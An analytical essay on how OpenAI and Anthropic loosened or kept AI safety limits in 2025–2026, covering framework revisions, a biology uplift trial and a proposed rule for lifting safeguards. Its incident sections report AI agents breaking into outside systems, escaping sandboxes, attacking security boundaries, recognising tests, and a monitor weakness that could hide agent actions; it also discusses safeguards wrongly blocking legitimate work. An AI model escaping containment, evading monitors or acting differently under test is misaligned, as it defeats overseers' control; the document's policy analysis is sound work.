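OpenAI now sets its thresholds in a document called the Preparedness Framework. In April 2025 it stopped testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people, for example to swing an election. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that the company would instead restrict political campaigning and lobbying through its terms of service and watch for violations after release.

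A safety researcher from outside OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn anonymously that this was reasonable, because persuasion is difficult to test before release and is a vaguer danger than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. His argument is that the limit was unclear and hard to apply, which does not show that the hazard was small. If tests cannot measure persuasion, they cannot provide reassurance about it either. Studies had already found chatbots highly persuasive, although one use researchers tested was talking people out of conspiracy theories. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that detects AI-manipulated content, called the change a mistake because the models were becoming more persuasive.

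Monitoring could still be a better safeguard than testing, because the harm from persuasion depends on who uses it and on what scale. But with monitoring, the company learns about a manipulative campaign only after people have seen it. OpenAI could have kept both safeguards, and the difficulty of testing explains only why it might have wanted to save the effort.

The same revision allowed OpenAI to release a model it rated "high" risk, given suitable safeguards. Previously it had ruled out releasing anything above "medium". It would now consider releasing even a "critical" model if a rival had already released something similar. It also wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly.

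These provisions rest on the fourth ground, that rivals do not observe the limit. The argument for them is sound, since a second model with a dangerous ability may add little harm if criminals can already get that ability from another company's model. But this holds only if the first model is equally easy to obtain and misuse, and its developer does not later fix it. Two companies with the same clause could also each cite the other as the reason for relaxing. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that the clause foreshadowed a race to the bottom.

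### Anthropic's security standard of May 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. The company had not established that the model crossed the weapons threshold but could not clearly rule this out, and it described the safeguards as "precautionary and provisional", according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

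Eight days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the part of ASL-3 that concerns theft of the weights, a change that Anthropic (2026) calls a "minor revision". The standard already did not require protection against highly sophisticated employees controlled by a foreign state. After the change, it no longer required protection against any sophisticated insider or any state-compromised one.

The company gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. The weapons threshold concerns large numbers of people getting dangerous help. Anthropic argued that a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards on almost any question, was more likely to lead to this than theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so employees added little to the risk. ASL-3 also applied to models that could automate the work of a junior AI researcher. The main danger with those models was that one would sabotage the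 company's work from inside, which it could do without being stolen.

This is an argument about the size of a risk, so it belongs with the first ground. It may well be correct about jailbreaks, since better security for the weights does nothing to prevent them, but Anthropic offered reasoning and no measurements. Criminals outside a company often get in by taking over an employee's account, so a defence against insiders also helps against outside attackers, whom ASL-3 was still meant to stop. A thief might take the weights for commercial reasons, and copies could then reach people who want weapons. The exclusion applied to staff with access to systems that process the weights. People outside Anthropic could not tell how many staff that was, or whether the company would have met the old standard on the day of the release.

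There is a reasonable argument for changing a standard so late. When Anthropic first wrote its policy, it had to guess which attacks would matter for models that did not yet exist. By May 2025 it had a particular model, test results and experience of building the safeguards. A developer that learns most in the last few weeks will sometimes discover only then that a requirement is unnecessary, even if it is unbiased. Keeping the requirement would take security staff away from more useful work. Toxicologists accept the same reasoning when they replace a default factor with a measurement.

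But measurements of a chemical can justify a stricter limit as well as a looser one. If developers revise their standards late because they have learned more, some of the late revisions should be stricter. Developers also have the strongest commercial reason to call a requirement unnecessary when the model is finished, and outsiders then have no time to object before the release. Publishing the proposed change and the evidence for it a few weeks in advance would give critics time to respond, and the developer could still use most of what it had learned.

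Anthropic has relaxed smaller parts of its policy too, and it records its reasons in the changelog.

| Date | What Anthropic relaxed | Reason it gave | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full testing after six months of improvements to a model, instead of three | Frequent rounds left too little time for thorough tests | Cost |
| October 2024 | The ability to copy itself and survive unaided no longer triggers ASL-3 automatically | At the level first considered, this ability does not need ASL-3 | Smaller hazard |
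| March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests before reaching the current level | Thresholds do not fall neatly into levels | Cost and clarity |
| July 2026 | Fully unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees, instead of all those with regular clearance | Some details are too sensitive to share widely in a growing company | Cost |

The first change came soon after Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late. The delay was trivial, but rewriting a rule to fit a breach resembles what Vaughan described at NASA. Unlike NASA, Anthropic told the public about the breach. Rushed tests were also probably less informative.

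The third change was more controversial. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and Obsolete criticised the company for releasing Claude Opus 4 without fully defining ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and said the company's board must approve changes.

### Anthropic's version 3.0

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a threshold and the required safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped this commitment. Anthropic also stopped promising some of the stronger safeguards for future models, such as security that could keep out state-backed thieves, and instead recommended them to the whole industry. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic kept all the safeguards already in place.

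Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if it stopped to build safeguards while rivals carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. This is again the fourth ground, supported here by a forecast.

Anthropic did not claim that its models had proved less dangerous than feared. Two weeks before the change, it had written that it was becoming harder to rule out that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had crossed the threshold for automating a junior researcher's work, and that ruling this out took more subjective judgement than it would like. Version 3.0 then removed that threshold and the accompanying duty to argue that the company had reduced the risks to an acceptable level, although some of the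 same analysis may appear in its new risk reports. The remaining threshold was much higher and covered AI that could compress two years of progress into one.

In July 2026 Anthropic defined the remaining threshold more narrowly. One part of it concerns progress at twice the usual rate. If improvements in computing power and algorithms normally combine to make training nine times more effective each year, two years' progress in one would make it 81 times more effective. Anthropic explained that a model would not cross this part of the threshold if it greatly sped up research but other things slowed down enough to keep overall progress at the old rate. That makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway acceleration. But the result now depends partly on matters outside the model, such as the supply of chips, so the same model could cross the threshold in one year and not in another. A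 separate test covers models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost.

Anthropic's other argument for version 3.0 was that the old policy could bias the company's judgement. If finding that a model had crossed a threshold might force the company to stop work, everyone involved had a reason to find that it had not. Under version 3.0, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and can admit to a high risk without automatically having to pause. The company may therefore report risks more honestly, but an alarming report has fewer consequences.

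Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and the old policy already let it lower its safeguards if a rival was reaching the same thresholds without equivalent ones. They think it better to be honest about such constraints than to leave in place a promise that the company would break. They also describe an important change in the starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals lagged behind. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. As in a non-inferiority trial, the starting point matters most when the evidence is poor, because it then decides the outcome.

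Williams and Freund criticize what Anthropic put in place of the pause. Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to leave out of the published reports, and it must get outside review only in narrow circumstances. They argue that if the real obstacle is that companies will not act together, Anthropic should press harder for regulation that binds them all. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises but not the new reports.

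### The pauses of 2026

A few months later, Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some work after their models broke into other organisations' computers. These restrictions were short, and both companies explained what they did before lifting them.

In July 2026, during a test of hacking skill, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task, on the latest models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned training run for longer.

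During the pause, OpenAI tightened the isolation of programs written by its models and cut off riskier work from the internet. It also extended automated monitoring to all reinforcement learning in which its more capable models use tools. When the monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are supposed to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

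OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting the new requirements in place. Four days later, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to do so. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI was therefore lifting a restriction while its estimate of the hazard was rising, solely on the ground that its safeguards had improved.

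The published evidence for this was mostly about Astra's behaviour. OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks in which they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. On 9 September OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings, and mentioned evidence that the model can be aware of being tested. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, more tests of the same kind will not show how it behaves elsewhere.

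About three weeks after the restart, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models, this time for 11 days. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its research systems. The agents escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and tightened its network restrictions, and training resumed on 1 October.

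This was better evidence than OpenAI had published for the August restart, because the company tried to cause the accident it feared, as the NIH scientists had when they fed mice bacteria carrying a tumour virus. But OpenAI said only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so a harder route may exist. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found separate weaknesses in a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said that it had since repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not checked the repairs.

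Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems because an outside firm had set up a test environment incorrectly. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models for several weeks and briefly paused its own tests. Reuters reports that the outside tests resumed after the company added new safeguards.

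Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August. OODA Loop's article of the same title reports that some high-risk environments stayed closed until staff had reviewed them by hand or updated the monitoring tools.

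Anthropic had also become more pessimistic about the hazard. It admitted that its pre-release checks had given it no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and that the most worrying behaviour was still hard to find in advance. Reopening the environments in stages was a sensible response.

### Relaxing a safeguard after measuring less danger

None of the 2025 and 2026 changes described above rests on published measurements showing that a model was less dangerous than its developer had thought. The closest case is the narrowing of ASL-3 security, which Anthropic supported with an argument about how attackers would behave. The clearest claim of a smaller hazard came earlier, in October 2024, when Anthropic decided that a model's ability to copy itself need not trigger ASL-3. Anthropic explained that it had originally chosen this trigger to have some threshold while it worked out what the threats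 were. That is a good reason to reconsider a threshold, but the company gave no test results to support its new judgement.

Anthropic adopted ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. Obsolete noted that the company could return to the looser ASL-2 if further tests showed that the model did not cross the threshold. That would have been a better example of loosening a limit because a hazard proved smaller than feared. But by February 2026, further work, including a randomised trial, had still not settled whether the risk was high or low. Anthropic kept ASL-3, and its July 2026 policy commits it to maintaining or improving those safeguards.

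Developers do relax classifiers that block too many harmless requests, probably more often than the public record shows, since they may make many of these changes without announcing them. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had cut false alarms from its weapons classifiers tenfold since first describing them. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt legitimate work at first, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. It planned to adjust the safeguards and to give more people who defend computer systems access to the model's advanced abilities.

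A developer can reduce a safeguard's wrongful refusals with or without weakening its protection. Suppose a classifier checks a million conversations, 10 of which are dangerous. It catches 9 of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocks 10,000 harmless ones. If the developer retrains it so that it wrongly blocks only 1,000 and still catches 9, users get a better service at no extra risk. If the developer just makes it less sensitive, it may also block only 1,000 harmless conversations but catch only 5 of the dangerous ones. Most users would notice the same improvement in both cases, and only tests with dangerous requests would reveal the difference.

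## What evidence would justify relaxing an AI safety limit

Tests with dangerous requests show how often a classifier lets one through, but not how much harm the answer would do. That depends on uplift, which is how much more likely a person is to complete a harmful task with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise have. If a model gave people who want to make weapons almost no uplift, its developer could relax the safeguards because the hazard was small. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of uplift in a biology laboratory.

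### A trial with 153 novices

Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory methods. All had a four-hour lesson in using AI. A computer then assigned 77 to work with AI models and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The staff gave participants goals but no instructions, and participants had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

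The five tasks together modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had made them.

The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. With the classifiers on, a poor result could have meant either that the models lacked the knowledge to help or that the classifiers had blocked useful answers.

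| Outcome | Internet only | With AI | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Core tasks, estimated from a model of all five tasks | | | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical task of this kind, estimated from the same model | | | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The result surprised people. The investigators had planned for success rates of 40.4 per cent with AI and 18.8 per cent without. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27 and 12 per cent.

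### Why the trial does not rule out a doubling

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the direct comparison is very imprecise. Its upper bound of 2.62 means that if 6.6 per cent of novices succeed with the internet, the data are compatible with about 17 per cent succeeding with AI. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Someone who had put a 20 per cent probability on such a doubling should therefore lower it only to about 14 per cent after a null result.

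The investigators combined all five tasks in a statistical model. The model estimated a 1.42-fold uplift for a typical task and an 85.5 per cent probability that AI helps at all. This is useful evidence against very large effects, such as a fivefold uplift, but a doubling is well inside the interval. The investigators also chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

A trial would have to be much bigger to exclude a doubling. A rough calculation, using the internet group's success rate and assuming AI gives no uplift, suggests it would need about 460 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of getting the upper bound below 2. If AI raises success by a factor of 1.4, it would need about 1,500 in each group.

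Other results suggest that the models did help somewhat. In the cell-culture task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Although AI did not significantly raise completion in the trial, this does not show that AI gives novices no uplift.

### Why 2026 models need their own evidence

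The trial began with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, notes in an essay for METR (2026) that four new frontier models came out during the trial.

Newer models may also lack the faults that held the novices back. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a study for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, examined the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. In the DNA-assembly task, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having asked for the right pieces. But many had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those (41 per cent) succeeded.

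If all 60 had started with a correct plan and done as well at the bench as those who did, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better at the lab work, but it shows that wrong advice could account for a good part of the null result. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and that the older models handled badly worded questions much worse. Only another trial can show whether novices would now succeed more often.

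The developers' own assessments have become more worrying since the trial. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* described a model that outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user "significant uplift". OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November, introduces 100 routine tasks in interpreting laboratory data. It reports that GPT-6 Astra improves on GPT-5.6 Sol, though the models still fall short in some areas. Neither company's tests measure what a novice can do in the lab, so they are weaker evidence of uplift than a trial, but they do show that a reassuring result from mid-2025 cannot be assumed to hold for the models people use now.

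### What an adequate case would contain

The cases of saccharin, varenicline and blood donation suggest a standard for relaxing an AI limit on the grounds that the hazard is small. This standard is a proposal, and none of the changes developers have made so far has met it.

The developer would need a tested explanation of why the feared harm does not occur, like the one rat-bladder research provided for saccharin. In biology, the leading candidate is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up through practice and find hard to write down. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that biologists learn like plumbers or surgeons, by failing repeatedly beside someone experienced, so AI can add only a limited amount for now. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people confuse expert judgement, which takes years, with basic techniques, which a beginner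 can learn alone in weeks. In their view, the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic techniques.

The 2025 trial leaves open whether novices mainly lacked hands-on skill or good advice. More than half of the internet group mastered cell culture, which the investigators had expected to be hard because it takes hands-on skill, but very few people completed the whole sequence. A further experiment could distinguish the two explanations by giving a third group of novices a correct written plan from an expert. If that group also failed, hands-on skill would be the barrier, and better advice from AI would not remove it. If it succeeded, the novices in 2025 had mainly lacked good advice, which newer models may supply.

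The tests must also draw out everything the model can do. In the trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a picture of a failed experiment may help a model explain what went wrong. Yet people who used AI more did no better at cell culture, so more practice of the same kind might not have helped. An adequate test would use skilled users as well as novices, add the best available software tools, and keep the safeguards off. Righetti warns that trials with teams of experts will be much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define.

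The upper bound on uplift then has to fall below a tolerance set beforehand. The 2025 trial would have passed with a tolerance of 3 but not with a tolerance of 2. The right tolerance depends on how many people attempt an attack and how often they already succeed. Suppose 50 people a year try, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success using the internet alone. They would succeed once every 200 years on average, or once every 76 years with an uplift of 2.62. With 5,000 people trying each year, the same uplift would raise the rate from one success every two years to more than one a year.

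Developers can also change how much risk they tolerate by rewording a threshold. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, complains that Anthropic narrowed its threshold for novel biological weapons to whether a model can replace scarce human experts, leaving out other ways it might help. A model could then become more useful to an attacker while staying below the threshold.

Data on how people use a model can reveal something the tests missed, but they are harder to interpret than data on infections in donated blood. Anthropic (2026) reviewed misuse between December 2025 and August 2026 and tried to judge how much speed, scale and depth AI had added to each attack. Five of the cases concerned biology. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, reports that people rarely ask a model outright for a weapon, and that legitimate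 vaccine research often uses the same methods. A count of suspicious requests therefore includes innocent people and misses anyone who hid their purpose well.

*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an accidental experiment in which the company's biological classifiers did not run on the conversations of about 50,000 contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic later had an AI model read everything the contractors had typed, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from people the company had asked to make dangerous requests as a test, and the remaining 62 came from neither group.

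This is rare evidence of what people do without the limit, but the contractors were paid to rate answers, so they are a poor guide to the general public. The AI reviewer could also have missed well-disguised requests. Even if none of the 50,000 had bad intentions, the rule of three would allow a rate of up to about 1 in 17,000, or 600 people among 10 million users.

Someone other than the developer should then judge the whole argument. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded, after seeing some unpublished material, that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic may still have been right, but a developer should not relax a limit based on an argument that an informed reviewer finds inadequate. METR (2026)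 published two versions of its review because it expected Anthropic to revise the report, so outside criticism can improve a report before anyone relies on it. Anthropic says that wider review is not yet feasible because no well-established organisations exist to do it. Williams and Freund reply that a commitment to hire such reviewers would help create them.

Finally, the case for relaxing a limit must name in advance an observation that would restore it. For example, a developer that unblocked a class of laboratory questions could promise to block them again within a day if outside testers got significant help with a weapon in more than 2 of 100 attempts. The developer must also keep the old safeguard working. Righetti points out that classifiers for weapons questions probably took teams of engineers months to build, so a developer that let its old one decay could not restore the block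 within a day.

### Where AI differs from a chemical

Saccharin has not changed since 1977, so old experiments on it still apply, but every new AI model is a new hazard, and its predecessor's results are only limited evidence about it. Repeating a full trial for each release would take too long, since companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Righetti proposes running trials about every six months and using them to check whether cheaper tests predict what people can do in the laboratory. If they do, developers can use the cheaper tests between trials. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year, but adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants are in place.

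People also learn to get more out of an unchanged model as they find better prompts and jailbreaks and build tools around it. An upper bound on what the model can do may be accurate at release but too low a year later. Investigators would therefore have to retest the same model with experienced users and newer tools, and a relaxed limit would need an expiry date.

Access limits can weaken without anyone loosening them. Some developers publish only part of the design of a specialised biology program, to keep it away from people who might misuse it. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, introduces a test of whether AI agents can reconstruct such programs from limited public information. If they can, withholding the design protects less than it did, and a regulator who relies on its good record would overestimate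 its current protection.

Unlike a chemical, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested and then refuse, or perform worse, for reasons that do not apply outside the test. Developers can check for this by mixing test conversations with real ones and finding out whether the model can tell them apart. If it does no better than chance, its behaviour in the tests is a fairer guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Developers can also retrain a copy to do as well as possible on the dangerous task, which should bring out much of the ability it was not showing. A model is less likely to recognise a trial with people as a test, because a confused novice asking for help over eight weeks looks much like an ordinary user.

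The hardest case is when a developer publishes a model's weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, because the developer can't recall them if the limit later needs tightening. Righetti accepts running a trial after release only where the developer can still strengthen the safeguards. For published weights, the evidence has to come before release, and it has to cover the model as an attacker would eventually have it, with the safeguards removed and extra training in the harmful task. The tolerance should also be stricter, because the weights will remain available for years as tools improve and users become more skilful.

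### The case for relaxing limits

Wrongful refusals are sure to do harm now, while the catastrophe they might prevent may never happen. Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with a block on almost all biology questions, which went to a less capable model instead. Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, written by an anonymous biologist, complains that such rules stop people from asking about their own health or their undergraduate coursework. It also warns that strong claims about danger, backed by little public evidence, will bring heavy regulation and delay new treatments. Safeguards have also interrupted work with no obvious connection to weapons. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* discloses that they intervened in some tasks of a business-workflow test, and that Fable 5 scored zero on those tasks.

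Defenders often need the same knowledge as attackers. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by studying snake venom. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI's contribution to biosecurity deserves at least as much attention as the threat it poses. Governments have begun to act on this idea. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, partly to speed up work on medicines and vaccines.

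Supporters of relaxing limits can add that society has other defences and can build more. RAND's list includes screening orders for weapon ingredients, detecting misuse and deterring attackers. If these defences improve, a chatbot's refusal prevents fewer attacks, which could justify loosening the limit. Supporters can also point out that experts expected far more uplift than investigators found in the one large trial. That is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of disaster. But the experts also overestimated how well people would do without AI, so part of their error was underestimating how hard the laboratory work is.

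### The case for keeping them

Those who want to keep the limits point to the severity of the worst outcome. An engineered pandemic would keep spreading after the developer switched its classifiers back on, so a rule to restore the limits once usage data showed a problem would take effect too late. They also argue that developers can learn little from a period without attacks, because very few people would ever attempt one and an effective safeguard could also explain the absence of attacks.

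Their other strong argument is that the people asking to relax the limits measure the danger badly. The best trial could not rule out a 2.6-fold uplift, and it tested models that are now out of date. The tests used between trials may also be recognisable to the model. Anthropic's classifiers were off for contractors for eleven months, and the setting that switched them off also stopped the logging that might have revealed it. A developer that can lose track of whether a safeguard is running is poorly placed to promise that it will notice trouble and react quickly.

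People who want to keep AI safety limits go wrong if they treat uncertainty as a sufficient reason for every limit, since some uncertainty always remains. They can avoid this by saying which result would change their minds, and people who want to relax the limits should do the same.

### Applying the C/L rule to two safeguards

Much of this disagreement comes from treating all AI limits alike. Under the C/L rule, a limit can be lifted when the probability that the hazard is real falls below C/L, where C is the loss from keeping the limit and L is the loss from lifting it wrongly. The figures below are invented, cover one year, and compare two limits. One is a narrow filter that blocks questions about health and coursework that only resemble dangerous ones. The other blocks detailed help with weapons that could kill huge numbers of people.

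| | Narrow refusal filter | Safeguard against mass-casualty weapons |
|---|---|---|
| C | $2 million | $500 million |
| L | $20 million | $100 billion |
| Lift when the probability is below | 10% | 0.5% |

For the filter, C could be a million wrongly blocked questions at $2 each. L is small because the unblocked answers would help an attacker only a little, and the developer can block them again. For the safeguard, L is based on the assumption that if the hazard is real, a year without protection adds a 1 in 100 chance of an attack that kills a million people, with each life valued at $10 million.

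A few good tests could bring the probability below 10 per cent, but getting it below 0.5 per cent is far harder. In the earlier example, where the studies had a 5 per cent chance of a shared flaw, the probability never fell below about 1.5 per cent, however many null results came in. If models can recognise tests, a developer might repeat its tests indefinitely and still have no grounds for lifting the safeguard.

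The answer depends heavily on C, the safeguard's cost. If the safeguard also delayed treatments that would save 1,000 lives a year, C would rise by $10 billion and the threshold to about 10 per cent. Such delays are the best argument for relaxation, but the argument assumes that the safeguard is the only way to protect people. Developers can give verified researchers more access and keep the limit for everyone else. Anthropic offers life scientists models with more permissive safeguards, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms with different levels of protection. If verified access removed nine-tenths of the original $500 million cost, the threshold would drop to 0.05 per cent. Supporters of relaxation would then do better to argue for wider and faster verification than for lifting the safeguard.

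Anthropic's change to Fable 5 in August 2026 follows this division fairly well. The company had blocked some questions that were very likely harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. It then rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from outside experts and retrained it to block fewer of these questions, which cut biology-related interruptions by about 85 per cent in its tests. It kept blocking virology, toxicology and molecular design. The published evidence is weak because Anthropic gives a figure for the drop in interruptions but says only that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful content. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much the change reduced protection.

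### Writing down the assumption behind each limit

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Engineers write them for railways and nuclear plants. The author divides the main claim into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each, so a reader can see which claims the others depend on. For an AI model, the main claim might be that releasing it will not noticeably raise the risk of a biological attack. Supporting claims could be that the model gives novices little help with such an attack, and that classifiers stop most of the people it could help.

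Developers could use the same document to record the assumption behind each limit and the finding that would refute it. They should do this for the limits they keep as well as the ones they relax, since a limit can be too strict or too loose. The entries below illustrate this proposal and do not come from any developer's policy.

| Decision | Assumption | Finding that would refute it | What follows |
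|---|---|---|---|
| Unblock coursework questions | The answers give no significant help with a weapon | Outside testers get such help in more than 2 of 100 attempts | The block returns within a day |
| Keep blocking detailed weapons help | AI could at least double a novice's chance of success | A trial of the current model puts the upper bound below 1.5 | Reviewers reconsider the limit |
| Rely on a trial of an earlier model | The new model is no better at the tasks in the trial | The new model scores clearly higher on tests that predicted the trial's results | The old result no longer counts |

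In the second row, the finding triggers a review instead of automatically lifting the limit, because the same model might still help experts. The third row would have prevented anyone from using the 2025 trial to relax a limit on 2026 models.

Writing down an assumption helps only if somebody looks for evidence that would refute it. Developers can also leave out the most important assumption, sometimes without noticing they have made it. METR's outside review of Anthropic's report found inadequate support for a published conclusion. Reviewers of a safety case would likewise need the freedom to add missing assumptions.

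In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more ambitious programme, called guaranteed-safe AI, in which computers would do some of the checking. It would combine a mathematical model of the world, a written specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves the AI system meets the specification if the world model is right. The proof would depend on exactly stated assumptions. If an experiment refuted one of them, software could list every proof that had used it and reopen the limits that relied on those proofs.

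Formal proof of safety suits narrow systems best. Engineers might be able to specify that a program controlling laboratory equipment must never exceed a certain temperature, and prove that it never will as long as the sensors are accurate. If a sensor was inaccurate, they would know which proof had failed. Nobody knows how to write an equally exact specification for "gives no significant help to someone making a weapon", because that depends on what the person already knows, what else they can find and how skilled they are in the laboratory. For general-purpose models, developers would still have to rely on trials, outside reviewers and assumptions written in ordinary language.
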